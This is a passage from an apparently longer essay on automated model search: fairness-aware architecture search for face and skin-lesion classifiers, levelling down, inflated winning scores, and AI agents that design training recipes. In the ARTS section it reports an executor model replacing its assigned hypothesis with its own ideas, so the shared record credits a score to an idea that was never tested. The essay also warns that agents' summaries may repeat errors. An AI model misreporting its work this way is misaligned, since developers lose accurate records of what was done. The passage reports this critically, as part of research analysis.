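With weights of 0.5 each, the weighted totals are 2.2 for A, 2.7 for B and 3.2 for C, so A has the lowest total. With weights of 0.2 for error and 0.8 for the gap, the totals are 3.4 for A, 1.1 for B and 2.6 for C, so B has the lowest. No choice of weights gives C the lowest total. Varying the weights lets the search find good candidates from different parts of the front.

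Many other searches keep the weights fixed, as in the hospital formula with its single $\lambda$. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a developer who later changes the weights has to run the whole search again. The survey describes a newer method, by Sukthanker and colleagues, that trains a second network to turn any set of preferences into an architecture.

The search space for faces started from the Dual Path Network, or DPN, a hand-designed architecture that had the lowest error on both datasets. DPN repeats a block of three operations. For each operation, the program could choose one of nine convolutions, which combined three filter sizes with normalization before, after or not at all, giving 9³ = 729 architectures. The program also chose one of three loss functions, one of three optimizers and a learning rate. To save time, it first trained candidates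 for 25 epochs, then trained only the promising ones for the full 100.

### What the search found

The search returned three designs for CelebA and one for VGGFace2. Dooley and colleagues retrained each design three times from different random starting points and tested them on photographs the search hadn't used.

They also applied three standard methods of reducing bias to the searched and hand-designed networks. "Flipped labels" deliberately mislabels some training photographs of the group the network serves better. "Angular margins" makes the network separate the faces of the worse-served group more clearly during training. SensitiveNets adds a small network that tries to remove information about gender from the features. The table gives the results for VGGFace2, with the error first and the rank disparity second.

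| Correction | Searched design | DPN | ReXNet | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66%, 0.23 | 3.56%, 0.27 | 4.09%, 0.27 | 5.47%, 0.38 |
| Flipped labels | 4.95%, 0.18 | 5.87%, 0.32 | 5.73%, 0.45 | 5.75%, 0.44 |
| Angular margins | 4.14%, 0.25 | 6.06%, 0.36 | 5.47%, 0.26 | 5.23%, 0.25 |
| SensitiveNets | 6.20%, 0.41 | 4.76%, 0.34 | 4.75%, 0.25 | 5.03%, 0.30 |

The searched design was fairer than every hand-designed network in the table, with or without a correction. ReXNet with SensitiveNets came within 0.02 of its disparity, but had a higher error. DPN had a slightly lower error than the searched design in this table, but the paper elsewhere lists DPN's error as 3.98%, which would make the searched design better on both error and disparity.

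On CelebA, the three searched designs had errors between 3.2% and 4.1% and disparities of about 2. ArcFace, the baseline in that comparison, had an error of 11.3% and a disparity of 4.6. But the paper also reports an ArcFace error of 4.35% on CelebA, so the size of the accuracy improvement is unclear.

Some of the gain may have come from the training settings rather than the architecture. The search could tune the learning rate freely, while the hand-designed networks were trained at only a few fixed learning rates. Training settings matter in face recognition. When Dooley and colleagues tested DPN on another dataset, it identified 93% of faces correctly after training with one optimizer and 79% with another.

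The choice of search method mattered too. Two other multi-objective methods produced designs with disparities of 0.41 and 0.60 on VGGFace2 and errors of 4.8% and 13.2%. Both designs were worse than plain DPN on both measures. So a search with a safety objective can still return a network less safe than one people had already designed by hand.

### Whether the improvement carried over

Dooley and colleagues tested the trained networks on six other face datasets without retraining them. The design found by searching on VGGFace2 was the most accurate on all six. On AgeDB, for example, it scored 80.0%, compared with 71.9% for the best DPN.

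The search had measured only the gap between men and women, but its designs were also tested for fairness by race and age. On a dataset with labels for race, no hand-designed network beat the searched designs on both accuracy and fairness, whichever of five fairness measures was used. On AgeDB, the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups was 18.8 points for the searched design and 21.1 to 28.9 points for the hand-designed networks trained on the same data.

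These are good held-out tests because they differ in kind from the test that guided the search. A fix that treated only the symptoms of gender bias would not be expected to help with age. But a gap of 18.8 points is still very large, and the searched design was also more accurate overall, so some of the improvement in fairness may come from features that work better for everyone.

The remaining gap between men and women is also larger than a rank disparity of 0.23 might suggest. The error ratio and accuracy gap reported in the paper imply that the searched design misidentified about 5.2% of the women and 2.2% of the men, compared with about 5.9% and 2.1% for DPN. The search made the system somewhat fairer, but it still misidentified women more than twice as often as men.

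### Why the winning design is fairer

Dooley and colleagues investigated this question by training a small classifier to guess a person's gender from the numbers each network produces in its last two layers. A network can recognise individuals without making gender easy to infer from these numbers. Using the last layer, the classifier was right 86–91% of the time for three DPN networks and 70% of the time for the searched design. Using the layer before that, the figures were 94–95% and 68%.

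Gender information was also less accessible in the fairer network, which might be why it was fairer. So far this is only a correlation, based on one searched design and three versions of DPN. Researchers could test whether it is causal by removing the information and checking whether the gap closes.

SensitiveNets does roughly that, with mixed results. Dooley and colleagues applied it to eight networks, counting both datasets, and rank disparity fell in four, rose in three and stayed the same in one. DPN, the network in which gender was so easy to read, became less fair. Perhaps SensitiveNets removed too little of the information, or removed it too late to help. Still, if readable gender information were the main cause of the disparity, removing it should have reduced the disparity more often.

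The winning designs offer few clues about what makes a design fair. Dooley and colleagues observe that the search preferred a 3×3 convolution followed by normalization, but by the paper's numbering, none of the four designs contains that operation. All four contain a 1×1 convolution preceded by normalization, but it is unknown whether this is related to fairness.

An ablation could help answer this. Replacing each of the three operations in the VGGFace2 design with each of its eight alternatives, and trying the other two loss functions and two optimizers, would take 28 training runs. The study had already used 355 runs to survey existing architectures, and about 88,000 GPU hours in total. Dooley and colleagues ablated the search method but did not test the winning block in this way.

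By the definition used here, the researchers found a factor that affects the failure but not its root cause. They don't know how the architecture produces the disparity, and changing it reduced the disparity without removing it. Yet the improvement held on new data and for new groups. This is evidence against premise 4, that repeated search tends to produce symptom fixes, though it is weak evidence because the improvement was only partial. The search also didn't really replace investigation, because people had to discover that architecture mattered before it was worth searching for a fairer one.

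### Does the result repeat?

In *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS*, Das and Dooley (2023) applied the same approach to tables of personal data. Two of the datasets concern income, and the third is COMPAS, a set of criminal records that researchers use to predict reoffending. When they optimized only for accuracy, the search returned models that were sometimes slightly more accurate but much less fair. When they added a fairness objective, the models became significantly fairer with little or no loss of accuracy, and did better than 12 existing methods of reducing bias.

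This supports the narrow claim that a search responds to a safety objective when given one. But it isn't an independent replication, since Samuel Dooley worked on both studies. The datasets are also poor evidence about real-world fairness. In *Can Fairness be Automated?*, Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) found that researchers had tested most fairness-aware AutoML systems on one to four datasets, usually chosen from the same few. They refuse to endorse the existing benchmarks for claiming progress in fairness research. One of their examples is the COMPAS dataset, because good performance on it can't be tied to any effect on criminal justice.

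The most informative comparison comes from a medical study, *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It classified five skin diseases from photographs, far more of which showed light skin than dark skin. The search could change the architecture and the mix of skin tones in each batch of training images, and it used a loss function that gave more weight to images of dark skin. The researchers then tried different combinations of these changes. The unfairness score in the table is the difference in accuracy between light and dark skin.

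| What they changed | Accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MobileNetV2, designed by hand) | 81.05% | 0.2325 |
| The training method | 81.34% | 0.2105 |
| The data and the training method | 82.14% | 0.1528 |
| The architecture, by search | 84.06% | 0.1755 |
| All three | 84.24% | 0.1514 |

Searching for an architecture reduced the unfairness, as it did with faces. But changing the data and the training method reduced it more, and once they had done that, searching for a new architecture as well brought the score down by only another 0.0014. It mostly improved accuracy. (Another version of the search, which gave fairness more weight, got the score down to 0.0779.)

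In this case, the shortage of dark-skinned faces in the data seems to have caused much of the bias, and a developer who searched only over architectures would have been compensating for that shortage. Because the search did produce a fairer network, its results would have given the developer no reason to examine the data.

### Fairer because someone is worse off

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-served group gains or because the better-served group loses. Most fairness measures treat these outcomes as equal. Philosophers call the second outcome levelling down, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains why it is so common. Many solutions can satisfy a fairness measure that requires only equality, and when developers enforce it while otherwise maximizing accuracy, the optimal solution is often to make one group's results worse.

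The skin study shows how much of an improvement can come from this. Sheng and colleagues reported two searched designs, one chosen with more weight on accuracy and the other with more weight on fairness:

| Design | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 81.90% | 59.26% | 22.6 points |
| Accuracy weighted more | 84.37% | 69.23% | 15.1 points |
| Fairness weighted more | 79.58% | 71.79% | 7.8 points |

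The fairer design is clearly an improvement over MobileNetV2, with accuracy 12.5 points higher on dark skin and 2.3 points lower on light skin. But compared with the other searched design, about two-thirds of the reduction in the accuracy gap comes from doing worse on light skin. A hospital might reasonably accept or reject that trade, but it would need to see the separate accuracies to decide, because the unfairness score alone would show only an improvement.

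Some measures can even improve when everyone is worse off. Dooley and colleagues also calculated an error ratio, which compares men's and women's error rates by dividing one by the other. By this measure, the design from one of their unsuccessful searches was fairer than the winner, scoring 0.49 against 0.58, where 0 is perfectly equal. Yet it misidentified about 17% of women, compared with the winner's 5%, and had the better ratio because it also misidentified far more men.

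Defenders of automated design can reasonably reply that a search that also scores accuracy will discard many of the worst cases, since a network that gets fairer only by making more mistakes will score worse on accuracy. Weerts and colleagues agree that extreme examples are unlikely to survive on a Pareto front, but they warn that subtler ones are hard to detect. Developers could also measure fairness by the accuracy of the worst-served group instead of the gap between groups, because that accuracy can't improve just because another group does worse.

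That would fix this measure, but only for groups and harms that someone has thought of. Weerts and colleagues note that developers often can't anticipate which groups a system will fail, and that some biases don't show up in the data. If police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods than others, arrest records are a distorted measure of crime, and a search can equalise error rates on those records perfectly without correcting the distortion. *FairRF* (Hort and Sarro, 2026) uses multi-objective search for intersectional fairness, which concerns people who belong to several groups at once, such as Black women. This lets the search measure more, but a person still had to notice that intersectional fairness was missing.

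### The best of a hundred scores

The other problem would remain even with a perfect fairness measure, because scores are noisy. In the hospital example, the evaluator has 2,000 X-rays. If half are from women and the network is right 93% of the time, the standard error of the gap between men and women is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.93 \times 0.07}{1000}} \approx 0.011$$

or about one percentage point. Two tests of the same network on different patients could easily give gaps of 3 and 5 points.

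Suppose the search tries 100 designs, all with a true gap of 4 points. Their measured gaps will scatter around 4 with a standard error of one point, and the search will pick the smallest. On average, the lowest of 100 such scores is 2.5 standard errors below the mean, so the winner will appear to have a gap of about 1.5 points, even though it is no fairer than the other 99. With 10 candidates, the search understates the winner's gap by about 1.5 points, and with 1,000 by about 3.2, so a longer search makes the winner look fairer even when all the candidates have the same true gap.

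This can defeat a safety requirement. Say the hospital rejects every design with a measured gap of more than 2 points. Any one of these designs has only a 2.3% chance of passing by luck. But the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{100} \approx 0.90$$

The search would therefore satisfy the requirement nine times out of ten, although no design in it actually does.

If the hospital tests the winner on 2,000 new X-rays held out from the search, the expected gap is 4 points again, and the design has a 98% chance of failing. This test works only once, because if the engineers then try the second-best design on the same X-rays, those X-rays become part of the search.

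The calculation assumes that the errors in the designs' scores are independent. Real designs are often tested on the same data and make similar mistakes, which makes the illusion smaller. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors would halve it. But the groups compared for fairness are often small. If only 100 of the 2,000 X-rays were from women, the standard error would be 2.6 points, and the best of 100 designs would look about 6.5 points fairer than it was.

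*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examined how often this does real damage. It reanalysed the records of seven large studies, comparing the scores that guided each search with scores on separate test data. After excluding searches that had achieved almost nothing, the paper found that in about 60% of runs the final winner was no worse on the test data than any design that had led earlier. In about 10%, the winner was worse than the first design the search had tried. The problem varied a lot between studies and was most worrying for small datasets.

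These figures are fairly reassuring about accuracy, but less so about safety. Schneider and colleagues point out that a search uses its scores mainly to rank candidates, so an inflated winning score matters little if the winner really is among the best. But a developer deciding whether a system is safe enough to use needs the actual value. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) reports that there is no agreed way to prevent inflated scores during the search, although some researchers suggest splitting the data differently for each candidate.

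Dooley and colleagues protected their main result against this by using separate test photographs and several training runs. On CelebA's validation photographs, the searched designs beat every reasonably accurate network on both measures. On the test photographs, a version of DPN was fairer, although it made three or four times as many errors.

Their most striking result deserves more suspicion. When they combined one of the searched CelebA designs with flipped labels, its rank disparity fell from 2.18 to 0.03, which they describe as a 98.9% improvement on the fairest network without such a correction. But the same correction more than doubled the disparities of the other two searched designs, to 5.46 and 4.50. Picking the best of many results in a table is itself a small search, so the 0.03 could be real but needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it. Flipping labels works by teaching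 the network wrong answers about the better-served group, and this network's error rose from 3.25% to 5.20%.

### Can fairness be automated?

Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness can't be automated, though several of them develop AutoML tools and one, Frank Hutter, also co-wrote the face recognition study. They think that fairness-aware search is useful for choosing models and settings, but that much unfairness enters earlier, when people collect data or decide what to predict, or later, when people act on the predictions. For example, searching over architectures doesn't address whether a city should use machine learning to find welfare fraud or to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

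Weerts and colleagues also describe a version of premise 3. People tend to trust automated suggestions too much, so a developer may scrutinize a model labelled "fair" less than one built by hand. If the tool can't handle a problem, such as how to account for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, the developer may be tempted to ignore it because the alternative is to do the work manually. Developers also learn about their data while repeatedly revising a model, so automating those steps could lose the insights. Weerts and colleagues present these as risks and don't measure how often they occur. One remedy they suggest is to design the tools so that users have to stop and think about a choice before accepting it.

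But they also give reasons to think that search can add to understanding. Search shows developers the whole range of trade-offs, while someone working by hand might see only two or three. Developers can also use its logs to find out which settings matter. Perrone and colleagues analysed such logs and found that the settings controlling regularization had a particularly strong influence on fairness, and that more regularization often gave fairer results. Developers could test that finding on a new problem, which makes it more useful than the code number of a winning architecture.

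They also point out that a fair model for one setting often can't be reused in another, because the people, the data and the meaning of a fair outcome all change. The search process carries over better than any model it produces. This complicates the argument about repeated search, since a fairness problem in a new setting may come from a different requirement there rather than from an old cause that developers left in place. In that case, running the search again with a new objective is reasonable, provided that someone has worked out what the objective should be.

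Researchers have since automated more of the process. *MoENAS* builds fairness, robustness and performance on new data into the design of networks for small devices. *FairCompressAgent* (2026) has AI agents compress a model to fit on a reprogrammable chip while taking fairness into account. Such an agent might investigate why a compressed model is unfair, whereas an ordinary search would only score the model. Whether the agent does this depends on what its developers ask for and what they check.

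## AI agents that search for training recipes

Most of the searches described so far chose from a fixed list of layers or settings. An AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, doesn't need such a list because it can rewrite any part of the training code. It can also write down why it is trying a change. Agents could therefore automate almost every decision in a training recipe and supply some of the reasons that, according to premise 2, a search leaves out.

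### How much of model design is automated

Some developers already release language models whose architectures were partly chosen by automated search. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers built Jet-Nemotron by taking a trained model and searching for which of its attention layers to keep and which to replace with layers that need less computation. Attention lets a model relate each word in a text to the others. Liquid AI designed its LFM2 models, for devices such as phones and laptops, with a search that took speed and memory use into account. In both cases, people decided which kinds of layer the search could choose from.

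Agents do similar work inside companies. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at LinkedIn that takes a working model, proposes changes to its architecture or training settings, and trains the changed versions, typically four at a time. After each round, the system keeps the best version if it beats the current model. A search takes two or three days. LinkedIn ran the system on 100 production pipelines, and the final model beat the original on held-out data in 28 of them.

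LinkedIn's engineers choose the data, the metric and the time budget. They can suggest directions or rule out changes, and an engineer must approve a model before it goes into use. But if they suggest nothing, the agent reads the code and the earlier experiments and picks its own directions. An engineer can then approve a design without having contributed to the reasoning behind it.

These models recommend contacts and rank posts, so they are weak evidence about the largest AI systems, and they don't show what share of all design work is automated. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, argues that AI can search over more configurations of learning algorithms than researchers could explore by hand. If so, the share of design choices that no person has considered could grow even if companies employ as many researchers as before. Premise 1, that a growing share of model design comes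 from search, looks plausible on this evidence, but a few examples can't establish a trend.

### What an agent does in each trial

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, give a much more detailed account of an agent-run search. Each trial goes through the same steps:

1. An agent reads its instructions and a summary of earlier trials, including the failures.
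2. It proposes a change and states a hypothesis. In one of the tasks it also has to predict how much the score will move, and in which direction.
3. It edits the training code, runs some quick checks and submits the result.
4. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, trains the model and scores it.
5. The hypothesis, a summary of the edit, the score, the running time and any error go into a shared record, which later agents read.

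All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but each specialized in one area, such as architecture, data or the optimizer. They worked on three tasks.

| Task | Goal | Starting score | Best score | Trials | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Predict text well with a model and code under 16 MB, after ten minutes of training | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 | Do well on a set of language tests after at most 90 minutes of training | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
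| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible | 26.36 seconds | 25.15 seconds | 97 | 4 |

The Parameter Golf score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. NanoChat's score is called CORE, and higher is better.

Nobody chose trials or repaired failed ones while the agents were working, but the researchers had already fixed the tasks, starting recipes, limits, specialities and prompts, which included advice. In Parameter Golf, for example, they told the architecture agent in its prompt that its past gains had come from structural changes, and that an idea to change one number probably belonged to another agent. Some human judgement about what matters was therefore part of the search from the start. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the agents combined known techniques and produced nothing as new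 as the original transformer.

Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. Part of the speedup on CIFAR-10 came from skipping checks that only logged progress. Late in the Parameter Golf run, the best score went from 1.072251 to 1.072246, which counted as an improvement because any valid trial that beats the previous best does. A change that small could easily be luck. It is a hundred times smaller than 0.0005, and the agents' own prompts describe a run of changes below 0.0005 as a sign that a line of work has stopped producing gains.

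### What the shared record contributed

Of the 1,197 trials, 45 set a new best score and 592 produced a valid score that was no better. The other 560 failed, for example by crashing, running out of time or missing the accuracy requirement.

Agents repaired some of these failures with little diagnosis because the evaluator's output already showed what was wrong. In one Parameter Golf trial, an agent added a new term to the loss and got a good score, but its files were 2,056 bytes over the limit. In a later trial, an agent saved space elsewhere and kept the term. On CIFAR-10, a fast recipe narrowly missed 96% accuracy, and a later agent recovered the lost accuracy by raising the learning rate more quickly at the start of training. The corner marks in the hospital example are harder to fix because no evaluator would report them.

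The best diagnosis came from NanoChat. In the starting recipe, most attention layers attended only to nearby words, which in principle saves time. An agent discovered that these layers were running on a slow, general-purpose version of the attention code. It changed the recipe so that all 12 layers attended to the whole text and could use a much faster version. The runs got faster, which confirmed the agent's explanation of why training was slow. Later agents used the time saved for more training, raising the recipe's ratio of training data to model size from 12 to 100 and then to 130.

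Ning and colleagues reran Parameter Golf with different arrangements of agents to test whether the record helped. The table compares three of these arrangements, each run for 200 trials.

| Agents | Shared record | Improvements | Best score | Trials over the evaluation time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | Yes | 16 | 1.0731 | 19.0% |
| Ten identical agents | Yes | 10 | 1.0745 | 59.0% |
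| Ten specialists | No | 3 | 1.0774 | 61.5% |

The record seems to have kept the specialists from repeatedly exceeding the time limit, as they did without it. It must also have helped in other ways, although each arrangement ran only once. Among trials that stayed within the limit, about 10% of the specialists' were improvements with the record and 4% without it. The identical agents exceeded the limit almost as often as the specialists without the record, but they still found ten improvements, and their success rate within the limit was 12%.

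Even with a record, however, an agent can keep trying similar ideas. One agent working alone spent 35 of its 200 trials on closely related ideas, and 32 of those 35 crashed before training began. Its behavior resembled that of the programmers who kept pasting in error messages.

### Whether a written hypothesis is understanding

An agent can write a sensible reason for a change that works for some other reason, or for a change that does nothing. The predictions in Parameter Golf can help check whether an agent understands the recipe, because if it does, it should often be right about which changes will help and by how much. Agents presumably submitted most changes because they expected them to help, but only 36 of 900 beat the best score so far. A change can help one version of a recipe without setting a record, though, so comparing every prediction with its result would be a fairer measure.

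The code also may not test the hypothesis. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) divided the work between two models: a scientist, which chooses an earlier experiment to build on and proposes a hypothesis, and an executor, which writes the code. They found that the executor would replace the hypothesis with its own ideas unless its instructions told it to implement what it was given. If the record then pairs the scientist's hypothesis with the score of the executor's code, the score is attributed to an idea that nobody tested. Later agents will build on that idea, and so will developers who read the hypotheses but not the code.

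People can make this kind of mistake too. In the main text of the same paper, Juneja and colleagues explain why ARTS did well on a maze task. They say it found that the starting network lost the layout of the maze, fixed this, added a memory of earlier moves and reached a score of 53.0. But the search in the diagram they cite peaked at 48.57, and according to the appendix, it never ran a network with a memory, although the scientist suggested one three times. A score of 53.0 appears elsewhere as the average for a different version of the system. This may be just an editing error, but a reader who trusted the explanation would be wrong about what worked.

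Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*, take hypotheses more seriously than most. Their system, HypoExplore, designs image classifiers from scratch and keeps a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each hypothesis about what makes a design good. Every hypothesis starts at 0.5. After an experiment, the system changes the confidence $c$ according to

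$$c_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} c + \eta w (1 - c) & \text{if the evidence supports it} \\ c - \eta w c & \text{if the evidence contradicts it} \end{cases}$$

where $w$ is the strength of the evidence and $\eta$ controls how quickly the system changes its mind.

Suppose $\eta w$ is 0.4. One supporting result raises the confidence from 0.5 to 0.7, and an equally strong contradicting result then lowers it to 0.42. If the same two results arrive in the opposite order, the confidence falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and then rises to 0.58. The formula gives more weight to recent evidence, so a score of 0.58 doesn't mean the hypothesis has a 58% chance of being true.

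The evidence comes from agents that analyse each experiment. One looks at accuracy and training speed, and another looks at misclassified images. A third compares the new design with the one it came from and attributes the change in accuracy to specific differences between the two. If a run crashes or takes too long, a fourth agent looks for the root cause and records it so that later code can avoid the problem.

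This goes further than DREAM, which looked up a few symptoms in a table. But an agent that compares two designs and attributes the result to one difference has only proposed a cause. The system also tunes the training settings for each new design, so two designs can differ in both settings and layers, and only an ablation could separate their effects.

Koo and colleagues report that the confidence scores predicted results better as evidence accumulated, and that the lessons carried over between separate lines of designs. These findings are better evidence of understanding than a well-written hypothesis, because they show the system learned something it could use again. The explanations may still be wrong, just as engineers could rely on batch normalization even though its standard explanation was probably wrong.

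### Why a score does not identify a cause

A score gives more feedback than the one or two bits that Olah described, but it measures the design as a whole. If the design contains several changes, the score doesn't show the effect of each one.

Suppose a baseline scores 70, a design with two changes scores 74, and nobody has tested the first change alone. The effect of adding the second change is unknown, because it equals 74 minus the score with only the first.

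| | Baseline | First change only | Both changes | Effect of adding the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility A | 70 | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| Possibility B | 70 | 76 | 74 | −2 |

The scores of 70 and 74 fit A and B equally well, so the developer can't tell from them whether the second change produced the whole improvement (A) or should be removed (B).

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGLoop*, prove this in general with a similar pair of cases. If $f(C)$ is the score of a design containing the set of changes $C$, the effect of adding change 2 after change 1 is

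$$\delta_{2|1} = f(\{1,2\}) - f(\{1\})$$

The baseline, $f(\varnothing)$, doesn't appear in the formula. Measuring only the baseline and the finished design can't show even whether the second change helped or hurt, however careful the measurements are.

LinkedIn's agent produced one gain that is easy to explain and another that is harder. For one classifier, the agent made two layers wider and a standard measure of accuracy rose by 1.2%, so the extra width was very likely responsible. For a model that recommends connections, the agent ran 49 trials and improved the main metric by 9.3%. The winning version replaced several layers with one wider layer, used more of each person's connections, averaged four predictions instead of making one, and changed the training settings. An engineer who sees only the 9.3% can't tell whether all of these changes helped.

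The NanoChat result has the same problem. The largest single gain, 0.0334 out of a total of 0.0626, came when an agent used the time saved by faster attention code for more training. The starting recipe might have improved a lot with longer training alone, so the faster code may not explain the gain. A researcher could test this by training the original recipe for the full 90 minutes.

### Ablations that keep prerequisites

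Some changes only work together, so the obvious remedy of testing each change on its own can miss useful ones. Suppose the hospital's engineers want training to rely less on blurred X-rays. The first change gives every image a quality rating, and the second gives images with low ratings less weight in the loss. A search that tested them separately would reject both, because the first doesn't improve accuracy on its own and the second can't run without the first.

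DAGLoop is an agent system that Wang and colleagues built to avoid this. The name refers to a directed acyclic graph, which is a diagram of arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each arrow in the graph runs from a change to another change that needs it. The system works as follows:

1. A language model lists the changes in a proposed design. For each one it states the reason, the expected effect, which other changes it needs and how to test it. A second agent criticises the plan.
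2. A program draws the graph and rejects plans that leave out a prerequisite or go round in a circle.
3. To test a change, the system builds a control version that contains the baseline and everything the change needs, including the prerequisites of its prerequisites. It then adds the change and compares the two.
4. A change that is supposed to improve the score has to do so. One that only prepares the way for another has to pass a check of its own, such as whether every X-ray has a valid rating.
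5. If the changes can't work separately, the system tests them as a group and credits the group.
6. The system assembles the accepted changes, scores the complete design and uses the results to plan the next one.

The agent decides what would count as success before it runs the test. If it later replaces the quality ratings with better ones, the old result for the loss no longer counts, and the agent has to test the loss again.

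One of the system's tasks shows why the prerequisites matter. The task was to speed up a program that draws three-dimensional scenes by working out which objects each ray of light hits. The first change sorted the objects into nested boxes so that the program could skip most of them. With this change alone, a run took 16.9 seconds, no faster than before. The second change chose how many objects to leave in the smallest boxes, and the time fell to 0.17 seconds. A search that kept only changes with an immediate benefit would have discarded the first change.

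The sources of improvement are easier to separate in another task, where the agent had to find a sequence of requests that makes a data structure do as much work as possible, measured in operations called rotations. The starting sequence caused 48,656 rotations. A new kind of sequence raised this to 67,008, and small adjustments raised it to 69,847, so the new kind of sequence accounted for 87% of the gain.

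Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such tests don't identify a unique causal explanation, and that they depend on how well the language model has divided up the design. When the changes affect training, lucky scores can also mislead the system, as they can in a search for fairer networks. In the standard configuration, the agent gets six attempts at each change and keeps the best one that passes. Suppose the plan sets no minimum improvement, the agent measures each version once, and the change does nothing. The control and the six attempts are then equally good, so the control has a one in seven chance of scoring highest, and the change would pass about 86% of the time. Repeated measurements and a minimum improvement would prevent most of these errors, and DAGLoop allows for both if someone requests them.

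### Does looking for causes improve the search?

Even developers who care only about the score have a reason to automate diagnosis if it makes a search more successful. Wang and colleagues compared DAGLoop with Terminus-2, another agent system, on 36 tasks. Most tasks involve speeding up a program rather than training a model. Each task has its own scoring rule, with a maximum score of 1.

| Language model | DAGLoop | Terminus-2 |
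|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 with maximum reasoning | 0.6459 | 0.5831 |
| GLM-5.2 without reasoning | 0.5485 | 0.4266 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash without reasoning | 0.5340 | 0.4202 |

In the main comparison, shown in the first row, DAGLoop did better than Terminus-2 on 19 tasks, equally well on seven and worse on ten. But two tasks account for about 77% of its lead. On one, fine-tuning an image generator, DAGLoop scored 1 and Terminus-2 scored 0. On the other, running a language model for many users at once, DAGLoop scored 0.74 and Terminus-2 scored almost 0. Without these two tasks, the lead shrinks from 0.063 to about 0.015. The lead without reasoning, shown in the second row, is spread much more evenly across tasks, since the same two contribute only about 4% of it.

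The comparison also favours DAGLoop in at least one way, because its figures are one selected result for each task, while those for Terminus-2 are averages of two runs. Neither system had a time limit, so DAGLoop may also have worked longer. The main comparison is inconclusive for training recipes. On the six tasks that appear to involve training a model, DAGLoop won two, drew one and lost three.

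Even a large lead over Terminus-2 wouldn't show that the ablations caused it. DAGLoop also searches the literature, has a second agent criticise its plans and keeps detailed records of its experiments. Wang and colleagues compared the complete system with Terminus-2 but did not test a version without the graph. They themselves prove that comparing a baseline with a finished design that has several changes can't reveal what any one change contributed.

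Their worked examples make the question harder, because they show that knowing why a design works doesn't necessarily lead to a better one. They describe the chain of ablations for five tasks, and Terminus-2 scored higher on three of them, including the program that draws scenes and the search for rotations. On those three, the agent had a record of which change had produced which part of its gain, but Terminus-2 found a better solution without keeping one.

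ARTS, the system with a scientist and an executor, gives somewhat different evidence. When a change makes the score worse, the scientist reads the code and the training log to decide whether the idea was bad or the executor carried it out badly. In one task, the system classified brain activity from electrical recordings. An image network applied to pictures of the signals had an error of 0.557 (a measure of how far its predicted probabilities were from the right ones). The next two changes gave higher errors, 0.702 and 0.565. The scientist noticed that the error had still been falling when training stopped in both runs, concluded that the networks needed more training, and kept working on the same idea. The error eventually fell to 0.467.

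A rival search called AIRA, which chooses what to work on by score, had begun with a similar network and an error of 0.513. It moved on to other approaches, two of which ended with errors of 4.08 and 9.43, and never went back. A diagnosis that took little compute kept ARTS from abandoning a good idea. But ARTS made several changes before its error reached 0.467, so the result doesn't prove that too little training had been the problem.

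Juneja and colleagues report that ARTS had the best result on 16 of 22 tasks and an average score 15.3% higher than the leading alternative. ARTS used OpenAI's o3 model for planning, while all the methods shared another model for writing code, so some of the gain may come from a stronger planner. When they removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the initial audit caused one of the largest losses. In this audit, the scientist has to study the data, the code and the scoring rule before it can run any experiments. Without it, the score on the brain activity task fell from 0.81 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 matches the best human result. This is better evidence that investigating improves results, though it concerns understanding the task rather than diagnosing a failure.

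At least one of the 16 wins needs its own diagnosis. The task was to predict which *Titanic* passengers survived, and ARTS was right 98% of the time. The rival methods all scored at least 94%, while the best human result listed is 83%. Better modelling is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The programs may have found a clue that gives away the answer, just as the X-ray network relied on corner marks.

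These studies make it plausible, but don't establish, that looking for causes improves a search. They do show that automation and diagnosis needn't compete. Agents already use a search's budget to compare designs that differ by one change and to find out why runs failed, which can keep them from wasting trials. Premise 2 therefore needs revising. It was true of DARTS and most AutoML tools, but an agent can return hypotheses and the results of testing them, as well as a design and a score.

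### Who has the knowledge

All of this can happen without any developer learning from it. The system automatically puts a summary of the record in the next agent's instructions, but a developer has to make time to read the trials. Reading all 1,197 at five minutes each would take about 100 hours, and nobody is required to do so when the final recipe already has a good score.

Developers can get most of the benefit from much less reading. LinkedIn's system writes a final report with its findings, dead ends and a recommendation. DAGLoop's records are also quicker to study than a list of scores, because they link each result to the change being tested and the conditions under which the result held. An engineer could begin with the changes that survived. But an agent's summary may contain the same errors as its hypotheses, so she would need to check some of it against the code and raw results.

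If a model fails later, an agent could consult its records and repair the model, perhaps correctly. This might be enough for a recommendation system. Relying on the agent is riskier if its records are wrong or the failure involves something the evaluator never measured, because the developers would then have to investigate a recipe they had never understood. A company could test its developers' understanding in advance by asking them to predict the result of an ablation in which an agent removes one of the changes in their recipe.

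## Automated researchers on weak-to-strong training

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a model when its supervision is poor. This is a safety problem, unlike recommending contacts or classifying small photographs. Anthropic's researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on a model the company had released, but it made no measurable difference.

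### Learning from a weaker teacher

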